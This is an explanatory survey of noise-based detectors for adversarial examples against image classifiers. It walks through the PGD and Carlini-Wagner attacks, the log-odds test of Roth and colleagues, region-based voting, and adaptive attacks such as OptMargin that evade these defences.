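# Detecting adversarial examples by their response to random noise

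## Classifiers, adversarial examples and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that the classifier labels as a different object. Malware filters and speech recognisers have the same weakness, which matters wherever someone could gain from a wrong answer. Some defences are meant to make the classifier resistant, while others leave it unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs.

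One family of detectors adds random noise to an input and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The premise is that noise changes the output more for adversarial inputs than for clean ones. This was true of the attacks researchers first tested. Later attackers designed adversarial inputs to evade the detector, and these were about as stable under noise as clean inputs.

### From pixels to a predicted class

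A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1.

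A neural network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck on an image. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, so the classifier predicts cat.

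Much of the work on noise uses differences between logits. The log-odds of a class is its logit minus the logit of the predicted class, so in the example dog has log-odds of −2 and truck of −5. The name fits because the logarithm of the ratio of dog's probability to cat's, 11.8/87.6, is also about −2. Log-odds are negative for every class the classifier does not predict and reach zero at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for first place. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) built their detector on log-odds in *The Odds are Odd*, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), an attack on that detector, uses the same sign convention. If the cat image's logits average 3.5, 2.3 and −0.8 over many draws of random noise, the log-odds of dog has risen from −2 to −1.2, a log-odds shift of +0.8.

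### The perturbation budget

An adversarial example is, by the standard definition, an altered image x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a distance ε, the perturbation budget, of the original image x. The budget rules out changes such as replacing a cat with a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker chose.

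The two common measures of distance are L-infinity, the largest change to any single value, and L2, the Euclidean length of all the changes together. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. A red value of 100 can then become anything from 92 to 108, and each of the other 3,071 values can also change by up to eight levels at the same time. If every value changes by the full eight levels, the L2 length is about 1.74, on a scale where changing one value from 0 to 255 has length 1.

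Roth and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255 because it was the smallest at which nearly every attack on their CIFAR-10 models succeeded. At that budget, the accuracy of their largest network fell from 96.2% to 2.6%. A budget of 2/255 was enough for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Deep networks tolerate random noise fairly well, so the damage comes from the direction of the change more than from its size.

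In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call budgets of this kind a highly limited model of real threats, since a real attacker need not keep every pixel within eight levels. They defend the model as a minimum test, because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

### Two attacks and where they end up

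Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks for the worst error that the budget allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is a loss that grows as the classifier gives the true class y a lower probability. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to move each of the 3,072 values to raise the loss. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so each value moves by the full step size α. The projection Π then clips any change larger than ε back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and, when training on CIFAR-10, took seven steps of two pixel levels each under a budget of eight. Without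 clipping, those steps could move a value by fourteen levels. For an L2 budget, the step uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its sign. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the true one.

PGD continues after the image crosses the decision boundary. Once the classifier labels the cat a dog, the loss can still rise as the probability of cat falls further, so PGD uses its remaining steps to increase it. The attack tends to finish deep inside the wrong class, where the classifier is confident in its error. The exact end point varies a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around the same image, they reached many separate maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them.

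The other standard attack asks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

where t is now the target class. The inner difference is a margin, the best rival logit minus the target's logit. With dog as the target, the cat image starts with a margin of 4 − 2 = 2. The constant c weighs the margin against the size of the change, and a binary search finds the smallest c that still produces the target class. The number κ sets how far the target must lead. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0, and in that case the second term bottoms out as soon as dog draws level with cat. From there on only the distance term is left, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The result is a point just past the boundary, with its two top logits almost equal. Changes this small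 do not always survive rounding to whole pixel levels, so the attack includes a search over neighbouring pixel values for cases where rounding spoils the result.

Carlini and Wagner worked with logits because no single value of c suits a loss computed from the probabilities. They measured that loss's average gradient as about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. Logits change far more evenly between the two images.

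With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target class leads by κ in the logits, which gives high-confidence examples much like those from PGD. The margin loss can also be used without the search for the smallest change. Mądry and colleagues minimised it with PGD inside a fixed budget, once with κ = 50. A results table that lists "Carlini-Wagner" may therefore refer to points at the decision boundary or far beyond it, which makes a large difference to a detector that relies on noise.

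### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score from the input and flags the input as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold. In the log-odds test, for example, the score is computed from the log-odds shifts. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

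A detection rate therefore means nothing without a false positive rate. A detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, and one that flags half of all inputs at random has a detection rate of 50%. Carlini and Wagner (2017) surveyed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and retested two methods that train a network to recognise adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, these methods caught 70% of adversarial images but also flagged 40% of clean ones. If one input in a hundred is adversarial, such a detector would flag 70 adversarial inputs and 3,960 clean ones out of 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be genuine. Even with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, half of a detector's alarms would be false.

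How good a detector looks can depend on the choice of threshold. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) compares several detectors at two false positive rates under the same attacks. Against one attack, the detector SID had a robust accuracy (the study's measure of success under attack) of 8.9% at a 5% false positive rate and 50.9% at a 50% false positive rate. At the 50% rate, flagging inputs at random would also catch half of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the full curve of detection rate against false positive rate. Some papers give the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

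A detector's false positive rate also depends on which inputs count as clean. Carlini and colleagues point out that in some applications a system must still classify images that are noisy for innocent reasons, and a rate measured on test photographs with little noise may be too low there.

### What the attacker knows

Every such figure also depends on how much the attacker knew about the system. A white-box attacker knows both the classifier and the detector, including their parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. A black-box attacker can only query the system, or train a substitute model and attack that instead. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the real model too. An attack that relies on queries may need only dozens if it can read the scores, but thousands if it sees only the predicted class.

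Usage varies, and this causes real confusion. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) applies "gray-box" to an attacker with partial knowledge of the classifier, such as its training data, and grades knowledge of the detector separately as zero, limited or perfect. Roth and colleagues describe their default attack as white-box PGD. It does use the classifier's gradients, but it takes no account of the noise test, so with respect to the detector it is a gray-box attack. (They tested counter-attacks separately.)

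An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of any evaluation, and they see very little value in results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Yet *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) reports that the large majority of the detector papers it examines tested only fixed attacks and claimed robustness against all of them. One working attack refutes a defence, but no number of failed attacks, even adaptive ones, proves it sound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, including the log-odds test, although almost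 all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

### Averaging over a random defence

Kerckhoffs' principle allows a detector to draw new noise for every input and keep the draws secret, as long as its security does not depend on hiding the noise distribution. Fresh noise hinders a simple gradient attack, because the gradient for one draw shows how to fool the classifier under that draw, and the next draw may require a different change to the input.

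The remedy is to optimise the average. If η is the random noise and E stands for the average over its distribution, then

∇E[L(x + η, y)] = E[∇L(x + η, y)] ≈ (1/n) · ( ∇L(x + η₁, y) + … + ∇L(x + ηₙ, y) )

The attacker draws n samples of noise, computes the gradient for each, and uses the mean in place of the ordinary gradient in PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's actual draws, because samples from the same distribution work as well. Each step requires computing n gradients instead of one.

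Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method under the name expectation over transformation. They wanted adversarial objects that would still fool a classifier despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and camera noise, and they printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then used it against defences that randomise their inputs. Carlini and Wagner had already used a similar method in their survey, against a detector that switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. They summed the margin loss over many such random networks and evaded the detector almost every time, although this required larger changes to the inputs. In each case the attack produces an input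 that keeps its wrong label across the random draws, and a detector based on noise relies on such inputs being rare.

Some defences add noise to the input to try to restore the right label, although Roth and colleagues note that plain, unstructured noise usually reduces accuracy too much to justify what it recovers. Others randomise their outputs to mislead attackers who rely on queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), for example, multiplies the logits by a random factor, which falsifies the scores without changing the predicted class. A detector of the kind that Roth and colleagues proposed instead compares the classifier's output before and after adding noise to the input, and flags the input if the difference is larger than expected for clean inputs.

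## Why an adversarial input might be fragile under noise

Noise-based detectors depend on an argument that Roth and colleagues give in its fullest form. A model's output on a clean input is stable under small noise, because developers often train with added noise or other regularisation to make it so. An attack searches thousands of pixel values for a particular combination of changes that makes the model misclassify a particular image. Random noise disturbs that combination, so the wrong class loses part of its lead and the output drifts back towards the true class.

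Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks on many existing networks find perturbations that "overfit to specifics of x". An adversarial image plus noise has the same pixels as a noisy copy of the clean image plus the adversarial perturbation, so the conjecture concerns how well a perturbation computed for one image works on slightly different versions of that image. Roth and colleagues also expect noise to slightly raise the log-odds of the other classes for clean images, as the classifier becomes less certain, so a detector needs adversarial inputs to shift by clearly more than that.

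### Noise and a flat decision boundary

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes that computes a score w·x + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is flat. Suppose an input lies at distance r from the boundary and every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With 3,072 values and σ = 0.01, the noise has a total length of about 0.55, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score unchanged. The part that points across the boundary is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The prediction flips if that number carries the input further than r towards the other side:

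P(flip) = Φ(−r/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise flips the prediction about 50% of the time just past the boundary, where r is close to zero. The rate falls to 16% at r = σ, 2.3% at 2σ, and 0.13% at 3σ.

An attacker who has crossed the boundary can gain this stability by continuing in the same direction. With σ = 0.01, going 3σ deeper adds 0.03 to the L2 length of the perturbation. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74, but all of it counts only if the score depends equally strongly on every value. If the weights instead follow a normal distribution, the same budget moves the image about 1.39 in the useful direction, still more than forty times the 0.03 needed. In this model, an adversarial input is fragile because the attack stopped close to the boundary, though it could have continued. Noise would flip the results of the original Carlini-Wagner attack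 with κ = 0 about half the time, but would almost never flip those of PGD.

In this model, an adversarial input is exactly as stable under noise as the original image if it lies as far beyond the boundary as the original lay in front of it. Whatever the value of σ, this requires a perturbation twice as large as the smallest successful one. Adversarial inputs must be more fragile than their originals only if the attacker is limited to smaller perturbations than this. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, which has a flat boundary of this kind, the distance to the boundary also determines the classifier's confidence. An attacker who matches a clean input's confidence in this classifier therefore also matches its stability under noise.

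A flat boundary predicts the distance from a clean image to its nearest error surprisingly well, even though real networks have curved boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the formula in reverse. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error must be about 0.23 away, while the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.5 away. Most of the paper's test points for trained networks fell close to this relation, so adversarial examples are about as near to clean images as the networks' ordinary errors under noise would suggest.

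A linear classifier, however, produces no drift towards the true class. Noise with an average of zero leaves the average logits unchanged, so the average log-odds shift is zero for every input, clean or adversarial. The chance of a flip never exceeds 50%, so the true class is never the majority prediction among noisy copies of an adversarial input. If real adversarial inputs do drift back, the network must respond nonlinearly to small changes around them.

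### Adversarial cones

Roth and colleagues plotted the probability of the true class over a plane to show this curvature. One axis runs from the clean image through the adversarial image and beyond it. The other runs in a random direction perpendicular to the first, and the plot averages over many such directions. At the adversarial image, the true class has a low probability, and a step to either side raises it. The wrong class occupies a cone-like region, which they call an adversarial cone, surrounded by the true class. If the boundary were flat and the attack took the shortest route to it, steps to the side would not change the true class's probability.

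Closeness to the decision boundary alone can't explain why the PGD inputs tested by Roth and colleagues were fragile under noise, though it may explain the fragility of Carlini-Wagner inputs with κ = 0. They measured the distance with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path to the nearest decision boundary, and added a binary search to locate the boundary precisely. The mean L2 distance was 0.37 for adversarial inputs and 0.27 for natural ones. On the straight line from the natural image to the adversarial one, the classifier changed its answer 43% of the way along on average, so more than half of the perturbation lay beyond the crossing. If the boundary were flat, these distances would make the adversarial inputs slightly more stable than the natural ones. However, DeepFool measures only the shortest distance to the boundary, whereas noise goes in every direction at once.

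Roth and colleagues expected noise to move an adversarial image's features towards the class of its source image, rather than a third class, because the source is much closer than any other image. They compared the distance from each adversarial image to its source with the distance to the nearest other image in the training or test set. For PGD at 8/255 the ratio was 0.075, so the source was about thirteen times nearer than the nearest other image.

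This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because any attack with the same budget would give a similar ratio, including an attack whose results are stable under noise. The ratio was 0.021 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.039 at 4/255, so it grows almost in proportion to the budget, as one would expect if the budget sets the distance to the source while the nearest other image stays about equally far away. Random noise also doesn't push an input toward the nearest image. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the line back to the source, so a nearby source doesn't explain the drift without the cone.

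Their other measurements concern the network's features, the numbers h(x) that its last layer receives. Each class y has a weight vector w_y, and its logit is the inner product of w_y with h(x). The log-odds of class z relative to class y is then

(w_z − w_y) · h(x)

and only feature changes along the weight difference w_z − w_y affect it. Roth and colleagues moved clean images in adversarial directions and in random directions of about the same length. The adversarial directions changed the features far more, and much more of the change lay along the weight difference between the true and the wrong class. They then added noise to clean and to adversarial images. Noise moved the adversarial images' features further along that weight difference, even though they credited each clean image with its largest alignment with any weight difference at all. This last result confirms the drift, but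 it doesn't explain it. A movement of the features along a weight difference is a change in log-odds under another name, and it is also the quantity that their detector measures.

Noise can move an adversarial input toward its true class without restoring the correct label. When Roth and colleagues added small to moderate noise to adversarial inputs, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of the strongest other class but never became the highest, so noise alone did not generally restore the right answer. By contrast, *Are Odds Really Odd?* reports that for targeted attacks with the Carlini-Wagner loss and κ = 50, the true class was on average the most likely over a certain range of noise levels. The two experiments used different networks and losses, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. The second paper also found no cone in plots for its own attack, which imitates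 clean logits. The inputs from that attack were nearly as stable as clean images, and the paper concludes that fragility is not fundamental to adversarial examples.

### Three propositions without noise

Roth and colleagues claim more in their abstract than these measurements can support. They say they give conditions under which detection with their statistics "is guaranteed to be effective". In the paper, they then prove three propositions about features.

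In Proposition 1, the attacker can set the features directly. The best change for moving the prediction from the true class y* to class z is then a positive multiple of w_z − w_y*. This is because any change is the sum of a part along this difference and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no effect on the log-odds, so the attacker can drop it, provided that the limits on the attack still allow what remains.

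According to Proposition 2, every feature change that switches the prediction from y* to y has a non-negative component along w_y − w_y*. This nearly restates the definition of misclassification, because the logits are linear in the features.

Proposition 3 relates movements of the features to changes in the pixels. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixel values. An attacker who wants to move the features in some direction can multiply that direction by the transpose of J and change the pixels along the result. If the features then move with a positive component in the desired direction, a small enough step brings them closer to their target. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the features has the same form. When the true class leads clearly, the gradient of the usual loss pushes the features along the weight difference of Proposition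 1. PGD therefore does approximately what an attacker with direct control of the features would do.

All three results describe how an attack changes the features, and none of them involves noise. They can't imply a response to noise either, because they hold even when the features are a linear function of the pixels, and in that case the log-odds shift is exactly zero for adversarial and clean inputs alike. A guarantee would need a further premise about how the features curve around adversarial inputs. For this premise the paper proposes the cone, which it calls a conjecture backed by experiment. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract, leaving open which kinds of network behave this way and whether any criterion could certify that the method can defend a given network.

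### A vote among random neighbours

Two years earlier, Cao and Gong (2017) had built a defence on the same premise in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. Their method corrects the prediction instead of flagging the input. They objected to detectors because someone would presumably have to label the flagged inputs by hand, which would not work for a self-driving car.

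They started from a small experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They took one image of a 0 and used three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the network label it as each of the other nine digits. They then drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube around each adversarial image, changing every pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the adversarial images, the network labelled a majority of these points 0, the true class, which could not happen if the decision boundary were flat.

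Region-based classification uses this observation to classify inputs. The classifier labels 1,000 random points from the hypercube around an input, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. Cao and Gong widened the hypercube in steps of 0.01 for as long as this vote was at least as accurate on clean validation images as the classifier alone. In the resulting hypercubes, each pixel value could change by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02, or about five pixel levels, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images remained at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

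Attacks that minimise the perturbation did very badly against the vote. The success rate of the targeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 100% against the ordinary classifiers to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Cruder attacks did better. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, still reached its target class 50% of the time on CIFAR-10, down from 72%. On MNIST, an attack that changed 72 pixels on average had a success rate of 53%, compared with 19% for one that changed only 19 pixels. Cao and Gong suggest that the larger perturbations probably end further from the boundary, which fits the linear calculation. Untargeted attacks, which succeed if any of the nine wrong classes wins the vote, did better than targeted ones. The untargeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 19% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images.

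Cao and Gong themselves reported a successful attack on their region-based classifier. Its vote has no gradient to follow, so they attacked the ordinary classifier and submitted the resulting images to the region-based one. When they raised κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the success rate returned to 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This took a κ of about 20 and 70% more perturbation on MNIST, and twice the perturbation on CIFAR-10. When they instead chose the smallest κ that worked for each image, the average L2 length of the perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.18 to 0.26.

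They also tried an attack designed for the vote, which stretches a finished perturbation δ without changing its direction:

x″ = x + (1 + α)δ

Doubling the perturbation gave the best success rate on MNIST, 64%. On CIFAR-10 the best was 85%, with a perturbation 2.8 times its original length. Stretching further lowered the success rate because it carried images past the target class into another. This is another effect of curved boundaries, since in the linear model a longer perturbation always makes the input more stable under noise. For the same reason, the 64% is limited evidence about the defence. Stretching is a poor way to look for stable inputs because it keeps the direction that the attack chose for its short route to the boundary.

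Cao and Gong considered the extra perturbation a benefit of the defence. They noted that people would no longer recognise some of the altered MNIST digits as their original class, so the true success rates were lower than those reported. This objection is somewhat convincing for MNIST, where the average L2 length rose from 2.01 to 2.65 even with the best choice of κ, but much less so for CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong left constructing adversarial examples that withstand random noise to future work.

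### An attack on twenty copies at once

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, took up that task with an attack they call OptMargin. It extends the Carlini-Wagner attack from one image to twenty slightly shifted copies of it:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′) )

Each term ℓᵢ is the untargeted margin loss, with κ = 0, for the shifted copy x′ + vᵢ. The shifts v₁ to v₁₉ are random orthogonal vectors of equal length, and v₂₀ is zero, so the unshifted image must fool the classifier too. On CIFAR-10, each nonzero shift had a root-mean-square size of eight pixel levels, somewhat larger than the noise in the vote. The attack is similar to a noise-averaged attack, but it uses the same twenty shifts throughout, which makes the optimisation more stable.

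He et al. tested 100 images from each dataset against a vote among 100 random neighbours, using the hypercube sizes Cao and Gong found. The table gives results for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with perturbation sizes converted to L2 length and averaged over successful examples.

| Input | L2 length of the change | Accuracy without the vote | Accuracy with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 96% | 93% |
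| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.25 | 0% | 5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.74 | 17% | 16% |

On MNIST, the vote had restored accuracy to 95% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but OptMargin reduced it to 1%. OptMargin's MNIST perturbations were visible and about twice as large as the smallest ones, but the original digit was still clearly recognisable. In a smaller test on ImageNet, accuracy under the vote was 64% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 16% against OptMargin.

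Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per value has a standard deviation of about 0.0115, so the linear calculation predicts that a stable adversarial example on CIFAR-10 needs a perturbation about 0.035 longer, or three standard deviations. The actual increase was about 0.07 for OptMargin and 0.08 for Cao and Gong's attack with the best κ. Curved boundaries thus seem to roughly double the extra length needed for stability. Even so, the increase is less than a twentieth of the longest perturbation that a limit of 8/255 per value allows. Computing time doesn't protect the vote either, since He and colleagues point out that the attacker's work grows by a factor of 20 and the defender's by a factor of 100.

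The last row of the table shows that the vote made no real difference to the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, even though the attack does not account for the vote. The attack changes every value by eight levels, even when a smaller change would work, so its successful adversarial examples usually end up far beyond the decision boundary.

He and colleagues also measured the distance from each input to a decision boundary in random directions, using 1,000 directions for CIFAR-10. Around inputs from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. This is direct evidence of the cone, and it explains why the vote corrected those inputs so well. The median distance from OptMargin inputs to a boundary was greater than the distance at which the vote samples, but these inputs were still closer to a boundary than clean images were.

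A detector could exploit that remaining difference. Warren He and colleagues trained a small network to recognise adversarial inputs from the sorted boundary distances and the classes on the other side. When they trained it only on Carlini-Wagner inputs, it missed 57% of OptMargin inputs on CIFAR-10 and 74% on MNIST. Training on OptMargin inputs reduced the misses to 5.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on MNIST, with false positive rates of 8.4% and 9.6%. They took this as evidence that OptMargin does not imitate clean inputs well, but left open whether a better attack could. OptMargin was not designed to evade this kind of detector, though. It looks for the smallest perturbation, and its loss does not reward going deeper once all twenty copies have crossed the boundary. Inputs from the fast gradient sign method were harder to recognise. A detector trained on them missed 33% on CIFAR-10 while flagging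 20% of clean images. On ImageNet the two figures were 41% and 39%, not far from guessing.

On some networks, moving an adversarial input deeper into the wrong class takes a much larger perturbation. He and colleagues repeated the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, a method known as adversarial training. The smallest successful perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.83. OptMargin needed only 0.89 to bring accuracy under the vote down to 5%, so a small margin was again easy to get. By the linear rule, however, matching the stability of a clean image would take about 1.67, which is almost the largest L2 length that a budget of 8/255 allows. When they required a lead of 40 logits, which may be more than clean images have on such a network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 73% of images, and its average change was 37 pixel levels. On a network like this, a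 tight budget might force adversarial inputs to be more fragile than clean ones.

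## The log-odds test

The vote that Cao and Gong proposed changes an answer only if noise moves most copies of the input into another class. Roth and colleagues presented a test for a smaller effect at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. It measures how far noise moves the logits towards some other class, so it can flag an input even if every noisy copy keeps the same predicted class.

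The test needs only the log-odds, so it works without retraining or access to the classifier's weights. A defender can compute the log-odds from either the logits or the output probabilities, but logits are safer because a confident classifier may give the other classes probabilities so small that they round to zero.

### From an input to an alarm

The defender first prepares a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a threshold τ for every ordered pair of classes (y, i). The mean and standard deviation describe how noise changes the log-odds between the two classes on clean images. Testing an input x then takes six steps.

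1. Run the classifier on x, store its logits z(x) and record the predicted class y.
2. Draw n samples of noise, η₁ to ηₙ, and run the classifier on each noisy copy x + ηₖ.
3. Average the logits of the noisy copies. Call the result z̄.
4. For every class i other than y, compute the log-odds shift sᵢ = (z̄ᵢ − z̄_y) − (zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)).
5. Standardise each shift: gᵢ = (sᵢ − μ_y,i) / σ_y,i.
6. Flag x as adversarial if gᵢ is at least τ_y,i for any class i.

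The class y remains the one from step 1 throughout, even if some noisy copies receive a different prediction.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier predicts dog. When the predicted class is dog and the alternative is cat, the shift for clean images has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the threshold is 2.3. The table shows the test applied to this image and to an unaltered photograph of a dog, using invented numbers.

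| | Altered cat photograph | Clean dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of dog and cat | 9.0 and 4.0 | 8.0 and 3.0 |
| Log-odds of cat | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Average logits under noise | 7.5 and 5.5 | 7.7 and 3.2 |
| Log-odds of cat under noise | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Log-odds shift | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Standardised score | (3.0 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 3.25 | (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| Flagged at 2.3? | Yes | No |

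Without noise, the difference between the cat and dog logits is the same for both images, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. With noise, the altered photograph's average logit is still two higher for dog than for cat, so a majority vote among its noisy copies would probably keep the wrong label. The test detects the image because noise raises its cat logit by three relative to its dog logit, compared with about 0.4 for a typical clean dog photograph.

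### Calibration on clean images

Noise affects some pairs of classes more than others. It may shift photographs of dogs towards cat but hardly towards truck, so a shift of 1.5 could be ordinary for the first pair and suspicious for the second. Roth and colleagues therefore computed μ and σ separately for each ordered pair of classes (90 pairs in CIFAR-10 and 999,000 in ImageNet), using the training images of class y and many noise draws. In this computation y is the image's true class, whereas at test time the defender has only the predicted class.

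σ measures the variation between single noise draws, but an input's score uses an average over many draws. Averaging removes most of this variation, so the scores of clean images have a standard deviation below 1. A threshold from a table of the normal distribution would therefore give the wrong false positive rate.

However, more comparisons require a higher threshold to keep the same false positive rate. If the nine scores of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.3 would flag about 1% of clean images for each class, but about 9% overall. Keeping the total at 1% would require a threshold of about 3.1, or about 4.3 for the 999 comparisons of ImageNet. Real scores are not independent, because noise that lowers the logit of the predicted class raises every shift at once.

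For these reasons, the thresholds have to come from data. Roth and colleagues set them on held-out images to maximise the detection rate while flagging less than 1% of clean inputs. They allowed 5% in some later experiments. *CausAdv* (2024), a paper on a different detector, describes the procedure as tuning a threshold to maximise the true positive rate, but omits the essential limit on false positives.

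If every pair has its own threshold, standardising the shifts does not change which inputs the test flags. In the example, a score of 2.3 corresponds to a shift of 0.4 + 2.3 × 0.8 = 2.24, so the defender could compare the raw shift with 2.24 instead. Tramèr and colleagues call the step unimportant for understanding the defence. Standardising is useful for correcting labels, which requires comparing scores between pairs.

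Roth and colleagues describe the test as "completely attack agnostic", which is only partly accurate. The rule for flagging an input doesn't refer to any attack, and μ and σ come from clean images alone. But they set the thresholds on held-out data that included adversarial inputs as well as clean ones. Many combinations of thresholds give the same overall false positive rate, and the attacked images help determine which one is used. Roth and colleagues expected better results against attacks with a limit on L2 length if they calibrated on such attacks.

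### Noise sources and running cost

Roth and colleagues used uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise in their experiments. Uniform noise is equally likely to take any value between two limits, Bernoulli noise takes one of two values, and Gaussian noise follows a bell curve. They used each type at several magnitudes, chosen on a logarithmic scale to range from very weak to strong.

Each combination of noise type and magnitude is a separate source with its own calibration. The detector draws 256 samples from each source, runs the full test on them, and flags the input if the test is positive for a majority of sources. With ten sources, an input that tests positive at only one or two noise levels would pass.

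The running time grows in proportion to the number of noisy copies. With 256 draws from a single noise source, the classifier runs 257 times per input instead of once. With ten such sources, it runs 2,561 times. Tramèr and colleagues found two default settings in the released code, one with a single Gaussian source and the other with ten Gaussian and uniform sources. They said the second requires an extremely large amount of computation, because classifying one input takes thousands of evaluations.

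Most of this computation seems avoidable. Roth and colleagues saw no large drop in performance when they used only the best single source and fewer draws, which made the test about ten times faster. Calibration also takes a lot of computation, since 256 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images require 12.8 million runs per source. The defender can store the results, so this has to be done only once for a given classifier and dataset.

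### Correcting the label

When the test flags an input, the scores also suggest what the true class might be. The simplest correction picks the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most:

corrected class = the class i with the largest gᵢ − τ_y,i

This comparison includes the predicted class with a value of zero, so the label stays the same if no other class reaches its threshold. The same formula therefore handles both detection and correction.

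In the example, cat's score exceeds its threshold by 3.25 − 2.3 = 0.95. Suppose truck's log-odds shifted by 1.9, with a clean mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 3.1. Truck's score would be (1.9 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 3.4, which is higher than cat's, but it would exceed its threshold by only 0.3, so the corrected label would be cat.

This rule becomes unreliable when several classes exceed their thresholds by similar amounts. Roth and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression for each predicted class that uses all the standardised scores to choose the true class. On CIFAR-10, each of the ten models receives nine scores and chooses among nine classes. The model for "dog" can learn, for example, that flagged images with high scores for both cat and truck are usually cats.

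To learn such patterns, the model needs flagged inputs whose true class the defender knows. Clean images that the classifier labels correctly have no wrong label to correct, so the defender has to attack the classifier's training images and record the resulting scores. Roth and colleagues used PGD to generate these attacks. They acknowledged that the correction might then fail on adversarial inputs from other attacks, and tested it on two of them.

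They also considered the objection that a second classifier gives attackers a second target. They argued that this one is hard to attack because it is shallow and has few inputs, which depend on random noise. These protections are weak because an attacker can average over the noise, and a shallow model with nine inputs has simple gradients to follow.

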